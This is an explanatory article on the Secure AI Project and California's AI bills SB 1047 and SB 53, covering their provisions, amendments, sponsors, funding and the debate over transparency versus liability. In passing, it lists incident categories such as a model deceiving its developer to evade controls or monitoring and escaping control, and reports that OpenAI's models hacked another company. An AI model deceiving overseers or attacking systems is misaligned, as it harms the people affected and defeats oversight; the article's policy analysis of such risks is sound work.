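# The Secure AI Project and the move from SB 1047 to AI transparency laws such as SB 53

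## What was SB 1047, and who founded the Secure AI Project after its veto?

The Secure AI Project is a San Francisco nonprofit that develops and lobbies for laws to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. It co-sponsored SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 is a transparency law that makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. Developers have to be truthful about their safety practices, but they choose what those practices are.

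Exactly one year before, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 was a liability bill that would have set a duty of care for developers and allowed the state to take legal action against those who breached it. Both bills deal with frontier models, which California defines as models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The State Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed the final version the next day. In California, outside organisations can co-sponsor a bill, which means formally backing it and helping its author develop it and get it through the legislature. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. Thomas Woodside, who later co-founded the Secure AI Project, was a policy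 analyst at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, GSSR's page for a podcast episode from Georgetown University's security studies programme. In the episode, Woodside and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice discussed their work on the bill, which included meeting legislators and industry experts and amending the text in response to feedback.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

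The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model on further data, also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, was to revise the computing thresholds every year.

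The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned versions below the threshold. A company that released its model for anyone to download therefore kept some responsibility for what others made from it.

All of this served to prevent what the bill called "critical harm", its version of catastrophic risk. The definition covered the following:

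- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

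### What developers had to do

Most of the duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant halting training and switching off the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies running on other people's machines. The developer also had to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

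The bill's central document was a safety and security protocol, which later laws and debates call a safety framework. The bill required the developer to set out its protections, how it would test for critical harm, how its tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and the conditions for ordering a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had complied. The bill also required the developer to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a copy. The developer could redact trade secrets, confidential information and details that might endanger the public, but the state's attorney general could ask for the full version.

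Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release. This went well beyond disclosure because it let the state dispute a company's judgement that its model was safe enough.

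Running through these provisions was a duty to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law. The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met it:

- the quality of the safety framework;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

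None of the four was conclusive. A company could follow its own framework fully and still lose in court if the framework was poor. This is the clearest difference between SB 1047 and a law that only requires companies to publish a plan and follow it.

Several provisions were meant to show outsiders whether developers complied. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The audit would have covered all of the developer's safety duties under the bill, whereas the term "third-party audit" often means a check on whether a company follows its own safety framework. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters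 that make it work), the critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risks of critical harm had the same protection. An employee could report an unreasonable risk of such harm even if the company had broken no law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern.

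The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. It would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster intended to widen access to computing for research and based, if possible, within the University of California. The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only once the legislature had budgeted money for them.

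### How the state would have enforced it

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation and seek an injunction, damages and punitive damages. The largest civil penalties would have applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's thresholds, auditing rules and safety guidance before they took effect.

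SB 1047 already contained much of what later became the transparency agenda: published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill also included a duty of care, a ban on unreasonably risky releases, a shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The governor explained his veto in a short letter to the State Senate.

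Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by letting the state lower the computing threshold from 2027. But the objection holds for the $100 million cost floor, which was fixed in the statute and could change only with inflation, so no regulator could have extended the law to a cheaper model, however dangerous it proved.

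He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a system. Its requirements did not depend on whether a model operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and in his view it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This accurately describes the bill's structure, in which duties depended on a model's size and cost, but it is weaker as a criticism. The duties concerned mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, and a general-purpose model that answers routine customer questions may also be able to help someone plan a cyberattack.

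Newsom's remaining objection was that rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and should keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy". He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute, to California agencies' studies of the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, and to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

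In his veto letter, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", called for enforceable and severe consequences for bad actors, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing. He did not single out the duty of reasonable care, the penalties, the audits or the shutdown requirement for criticism, although his phrase about stringent standards may have been meant to include them. The letter therefore does not show that he vetoed the bill because of liability.

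Senator Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In a statement from his office, he also warned that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to help the state design new guardrails. Its best-known member was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill as harmful to American innovation (Fortune, 2024). Supporters of SB 53 later drew much of their case from the group's report.

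### The founders of the Secure AI Project

Woodside studied computer science at Yale and then became a junior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he wrote technical explainers for policymakers and did some grantmaking. He then took the job at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. An Encode press release from 2025, when SB 53 was before the legislature, listed him as co-founder and senior policy advisor of the Secure AI Project.

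Nick Beckstead, the other confirmed founder, is its chief executive. His personal page, *About Me* (2025), lists a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University and a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2014 he joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, as an early employee and managed grants in science and in machine learning for AI safety. He later ran the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and then served as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Woodside had worked for its sister organisation, and one of the two organisations had co-sponsored the vetoed bill.

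The founding date is less certain. Secondary accounts give either 2022–23 or December 2024. The earlier date is very unlikely because the group's 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, shows no assets at the start of 2024 and no donations in previous years. The group also spent nothing in 2024, which suggests it started late in the year, and Beckstead wrote in February 2025 that he had "recently founded" it. December, about two months after the veto, fits this evidence, but neither the return nor Beckstead's page gives a month.

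Accounts also differ on whether there was a third co-founder and on who is chief of staff. The return lists Beckstead as the only officer, working full-time without pay, and does not settle either question. The group also has a policy director, another former Open Philanthropy employee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

### Money and priorities

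The Secure AI Project is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby without the tight limits on charities. It took in $195,025 in 2024, all from contributions. The group says it accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments, but outsiders cannot fully check this because the public copy of its tax return withholds donors' names and, the Washington Examiner reports, the group does not disclose them. The newspaper describes the group as having staffing and financial ties to the political left, but it documents only where the group's leaders used to work and does not trace any donations. A spokesman told the paper that the group was proud to support legislators of both parties.

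One large donor to the Secure AI Project, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is publicly known because the fund he gives through publishes its grants. A panel of evaluators recommends an amount for each applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. Tallinn's programme had already awarded the group an advance of $520,000, and under the fund's rules the larger figure replaces the smaller. The $520,000 was more than two and a half times the group's entire income for 2024. The same round recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, so Tallinn was supporting co-sponsors of both SB 1047 and SB 53.

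In its 2024 return, the group said state and federal law should require large developers to publish the safety frameworks that many of them had already promised voluntarily, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and give developers "clear incentives" to reduce risk in line with the industry's best practices. The first two aims closely match SB 53, but Beckstead signed the return on 30 October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law, so the match is poor evidence of what the founders originally planned.

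The group also wants policies that go beyond those aims. When it endorsed Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate in California's 2026 election for governor, Beckstead praised his commitment to what he called "the key policies". According to the Steyer campaign's release, these were compulsory safety tests before a product's launch, minimum safety standards set by law, and a sovereign wealth fund to spread the gains from AI more widely. The first two would have the state prescribe safety practices, which a transparency law leaves to the companies.

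## What does SB 53 require, and how was it narrowed until it passed?

SB 53 began without any of the safety rules that had made SB 1047 controversial. Senator Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and by the spring it contained the two least disputed parts of the vetoed bill: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, lists three co-sponsors: the Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The last two had also co-sponsored SB 1047.

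The spring version protected employees who warned the authorities or their own company about a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It also protected those who reported false statements about how a company managed such risks. It applied only to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing.

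In a joint letter, the co-sponsors and their allies argued that existing law did too little to protect AI employees who report dangers. California already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and in older industries a safety hazard usually breaks some rule. But few rules governed AI development, so an employee who reported a serious danger might have no protection because the danger broke no law. The letter added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such concerns.

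The committee received no opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill did not yet contain transparency duties, so the vote is not evidence of support for them.

### The working group's report

The experts Newsom convened after the veto published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The report did not endorse any bill, but legislators drew heavily on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report's main recommendations at length in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

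The report argued for transparency because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they pose. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. If developers had to publish their risk assessments, policymakers and outside experts could use that knowledge too.

The working group thought transparency was not enough, because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. It called for evaluations by third parties, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to the company. Commenters on a draft had warned that there were still few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for them.

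The report also recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers in good faith, even if the company has broken its own safety policy but not the law.

The group's advice on which companies to regulate fit SB 53 less well. It accepted training computation as an "initial filter" for finding developers that deserved scrutiny, provided the state could change both the threshold and the metric. But it cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

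### The July expansion

On 8 July, Wiener amended the bill to add transparency duties. Developers of frontier models would have to publish a safety framework "in specific detail", issue a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. They would also have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, which may be more advanced than any they have released. The attorney general could later issue regulations changing which companies the law covered.

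The Secure AI Project and a coalition of other groups wrote a letter supporting the bill. They said it matched four of the report's recommendations: published frameworks, disclosure of tests before release, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They also welcomed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, and called the requirements "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

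The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a stronger bill, and on 16 July Wiener agreed to its amendments. The most important one required a yearly third-party audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The committee argued that self-assessment alone was like letting students grade their own exams. It delayed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

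Other amendments required developers to disclose the capability thresholds they used to judge risk and whether they could shut a model down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to be able to shut it down. The committee also added three tiers of penalties, with a 30-day grace period for the mildest violations, and exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law.

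### The September cuts

The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, a week before its final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September lists the changes since July, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns:

- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The audit requirement disappeared.
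- The revenue threshold for the full set of duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, including outside auditors and the "red-teamers" who attack models to find weaknesses.
- Risk assessments of internally used models became confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, counted as critical safety incidents only if they led to death or injury.
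- The attorney general lost the power to change the law's scope. The Department of Technology would instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature.

Two changes broadened the bill. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50, and every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, now had to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. The July amendments would have exempted companies with revenue below $100 million from all duties.

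Some of the cuts moved the bill away from the working group's advice. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but lawmakers removed the bill's audit requirement. The group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, but lawmakers raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

The committee described no role for the governor's office in the September amendments, although the final text includes praise for the principles of Newsom's working group.

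The Secure AI Project remained a co-sponsor throughout. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written just before the Senate's final vote, reprinted the coalition's letter, including its praise for a power of the attorney general that the amendments had already removed. The legislature's analyses record the group's sponsorship and joint letters but do not attribute any particular clause or amendment to it.

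### Supporters, opponents and the final votes

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It argued that SB 53 would hold all companies to the same standard, and that without it, competition could push them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The company also wrote that it already followed the practices the bill required, so its endorsement shows that a leading developer found the rules workable, but not that they would change its behaviour.

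Other supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other business associations opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

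In a joint letter, these last three groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. The working group's report supported this position, although the higher revenue threshold was one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The groups also feared that the required documents might expose trade secrets or help attackers. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The final law ties penalties to the severity of the violation but has no grace period, although the July amendments had included one of 30 days.

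The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### What the law requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold for a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply to this second group.

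SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Like SB 1047, the law excludes risks from publicly available information.

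**Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- its protections against catastrophic risk;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of using its models internally.

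The law does not set the thresholds or specify which protections are good enough. The company must review its framework every year and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

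Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

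- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can count before anyone is harmed. Members of the public may also report incidents. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

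**False statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53's new protections cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that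 it would have done the same without the report. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but it does not clearly protect those who warn of a danger that breaks no rule.

**Penalties and enforcement.** A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, even if they fail to publish a transparency report or report an incident. The attorney general's department told legislators it needed about $2 million a year in extra money for eight staff to carry out the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final text gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

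The law also overrides city and county rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It keeps CalCompute, which still depends on funding from the legislature, and requires a plan for it by January 2027.

The legislature states in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of the operative sections requires them to do so.

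| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own published framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
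| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30%, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

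### An example: a skipped bioweapons test

Suppose a company with $600 million in yearly revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a frontier model, then releases the model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under SB 1047, the company would probably have broken the law on the day of release, whether or not its safety framework promised the test, because its assessment of critical harm would have had to cover biological weapons. The attorney general could have sued and sought an injunction before any attack. If the omission had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the company would also have faced a penalty of up to $15 million, or 10 percent of its computing costs.

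Under SB 53, whether skipping a safety test is a violation depends on what the company has published. Suppose its safety framework promises a bioweapons test before every release. If the company skips the test, it fails to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or about 0.17 percent of the company's yearly revenue. The company must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency report, and falsely claiming there that it ran the test would be a second violation. An employee who works on these risks could report the skipped test and be protected from retaliation. But SB 53 does not give the attorney general a specific power to have the model withdrawn.

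If the framework does not promise the test, skipping it is probably legal. The framework must still describe how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might argue that a document that ignored biological weapons did not comply. A framework that relied on a weaker method, such as the judgement of the company's own staff, would be much harder to challenge. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, which suggests that a company may admit to doing little. If the company skipped the test, its transparency report would have no bioweapons results to summarise, and an attentive reader might notice the gap.

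If the same company had revenue of $400 million, it would not need a safety framework. In each of these cases, SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so people harmed by the model could still try to sue the company for negligence.

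## What lessons did the advocates draw from the veto, and do they hold?

Senator Wiener explained the change of approach to Frazier and Rozenshtein in a podcast interview, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025). He said SB 1047 was a liability law, and "that didn't fly". SB 53 became a transparency law instead.

The Secure AI Project's view of the veto is harder to establish. Woodside discussed the lessons of SB 1047 on the Georgetown podcast, according to GSSR, and later compared the two bills in The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*. The notes for both episodes list his topics but not his conclusions, and no written account of the veto by him has surfaced. Woodside went from working for a sponsor of a liability bill to co-founding a group that sponsored a bill without a duty of care. The veto probably influenced that choice,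 but this is an inference.

### What Wiener and the other co-sponsors concluded

Wiener had expected SB 1047 to be an ordinary technology bill. But people on both sides, he said, projected their hopes and fears onto it, and many described a far more sweeping bill than the one he had written. Critics also accused him of drafting it in secret. He replied that he had published an outline in 2023, about six months before the bill, and sent it to investors and technology executives. He had also shown a draft to people who later opposed the bill. Few of them responded, and the public fight did not begin until months after he introduced the bill.

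Wiener waited for Newsom's working group to report before he added the main duties to SB 53. By his account, two members of the group had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic. The sequence suggests that the governor's own experts should recommend duties before a bill imposes them, though Wiener did not present this as a lesson in procedure.

Wiener's allies emphasised other points. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, argued that state regulation "doesn't have to hinder AI progress", as quoted in Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). He also appeared on the TechCrunch podcast episode *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53*. The episode notes raise the question of whether "transparency without liability" is enough, but they do not attribute the phrase to Billen.

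Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, drew his lesson from the US Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. He told the San Francisco Public Press in August 2025 that the public understood waiting for Congress was "not a coherent strategy". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, the third co-sponsor, pointed to social media, which lawmakers had left alone until the harm was plain.

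In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Wiener and Calvin told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, what the state had lost when SB 1047 was vetoed. Calvin said the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Wiener, by then a candidate for Congress, said events had proved his critics wrong.

This is consistent with what they said in 2025, because a bill can be the better law even if it can't get signed. But it suggests they saw transparency as the most they could get at the time. The same may be true of the Secure AI Project, since Beckstead later praised a candidate's plans for mandatory safety tests.

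### The case for letting developers write their own standards

The group's clearest argument for transparency comes from Andrew Doris, who testified for a Nebraska bill in February 2026. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, he reasoned as follows:

1. Most legislators lack the expertise to write highly technical rules for AI.
2. Developers need room to innovate and to improve their safety practices.
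3. The state should therefore let developers write their own safety standards.
4. It should make them publish those standards, so that it can "hold them to their own promises".

Doris is right that legislators would struggle to write technical rules. Even developers do not fully understand their models. Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that the abilities of recent chatbots emerge from training rather than being programmed directly. That is a reason to avoid detailed technical statutes, but SB 1047 mainly set a general duty of reasonable care and left the guidance to a state agency and a specialist board. Legislators who lack expertise can delegate to a regulator as well as to the companies.

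A transparency law also needs experts to enforce it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialists to assess incidents and possible violations.

The case for letting developers improve their own standards is stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. A company that writes its own standards can adopt a better test as soon as it finds one.

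A company can also drop a good test. SB 53 allows this as long as the company is open about it, so the main restraint is the risk to its reputation. Wiener relied on the same restraint when his interviewers asked whether a company could declare that it had no safety policy. He said it could but would face "blowback", and he expected few or no companies to try. The enacted law is stricter than he suggested, because large developers must have a framework, though that framework could contain very little.

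Reputation may not be enough. The San Francisco Public Press cites Stanford University's 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which AI companies scored an average of 15% for explaining how their products affect people. That measure has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that the threat of embarrassment had not made companies open. This supports Doris's case for requiring disclosure but weakens his case for letting companies set the standards.

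Holding companies to their promises raises two further problems. First, if breaking a promise brings a fine, a company has a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. Second, somebody has to notice the breach. The Institute for Law and AI treats whistleblowers as a way to enforce SB 53's transparency duties, but the bill's last amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the newspaper that companies had wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity and of exposing trade secrets.

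### Does SB 53 answer the veto message?

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size and cost. SB 53 does not resolve this objection, because it keeps the computing threshold and only replaces the cost threshold with a revenue threshold. A small company with a dangerous specialised model is still not covered, and a company that spends heavily on training but earns little is now exempt from most of the duties.

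Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions, which the San Francisco Public Press presented as Wiener's answer to this concern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the final law dropped that power. SB 1047 would have given a similar power to a state agency, so on this point the law Newsom signed is less adaptable than the bill he vetoed.

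Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model also applies to SB 53, whose duties don't depend on whether the model is used for hospital work or poetry. But the complaint matters less now, because SB 53 does not impose the "stringent standards" he objected to applying so widely.

Of Newsom's demands, SB 53 best meets the one for evidence. His working group reviewed the research before Wiener added the bill's main duties, and the disclosures it requires should give lawmakers more evidence.

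The number of opponents is better evidence than Newsom's letter that liability sank SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations formally opposed SB 1047, while only six professional organisations had objected to SB 53 by August 2025, when it still included audits and the higher fines. This suggests that dropping the duty of care and the ban on risky releases removed much of the opposition, even before the September cuts. But the newspaper also cited reports of growing spending on lobbying, so the count may understate the resistance to SB 53.

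### Other reasons SB 53 became law

The legislature passed both bills, so the main question is why Governor Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. His working group explains this at least as well as the switch to transparency does. He announced that SB 53 built on the report he had commissioned from the group (Governor of California, 2025), so by signing it he was following his own experts' advice. He might also have signed a bill with stronger duties if the group had recommended them.

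Industry resistance was also weaker. In July 2025 Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies to ask for their views. Project Liberty reports that most executives stayed publicly neutral, while Anthropic endorsed the bill and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as an opponent. Both accounts may be right, since a company can be neutral in public and lobby in private. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill. The bill's weaker duties therefore partly explain why the industry accepted it.

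The defeat of the federal moratorium left states free to regulate AI and, according to Project Liberty, united state lawmakers in defending their powers. But the defeat would have helped a liability bill just as much, so it cannot explain why a transparency bill succeeded.

Publishing safety plans also appealed to people outside the AI safety movement. On a Lawfare podcast about SB 1047, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, called publishing the plans a good idea for the industry. He later described SB 53 and a similar New York bill as "technically sophisticated".

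One veto and one signature are too few to separate these causes. Wiener's lesson is plausible for California under Newsom, but the two bills do not show that liability laws fail in general.

### Is transparency enough?

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called the law "a good first step for transparency" and identified four gaps.

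SB 53 provides no way to systematically check that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also sets no minimum standard: a company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. No agency can update the law. A company that discovers a serious catastrophic risk in a model already in use does not have to reduce it, and the state has no emergency powers. The group proposed audits, standards set by expert agencies, and emergency powers for the federal government. It also quoted Newsom, who said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

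Wiener disagreed, saying in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The objection that the law would be hard to update applies mainly to a federal version, as Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 fairly easily.

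Singer and colleagues offer a broader defence, arguing that SB 53 produces evidence for later and better policies and that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. But Singer and colleagues also concede much of the criticism when they say that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government learns of serious incidents.

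The lack of verification is the hardest gap to defend. The working group called its approach "trust but verify", and Encode AI used the same phrase for SB 53 in a July 2025 press release. The legislature later removed the audits, which were the bill's main means of independent verification.

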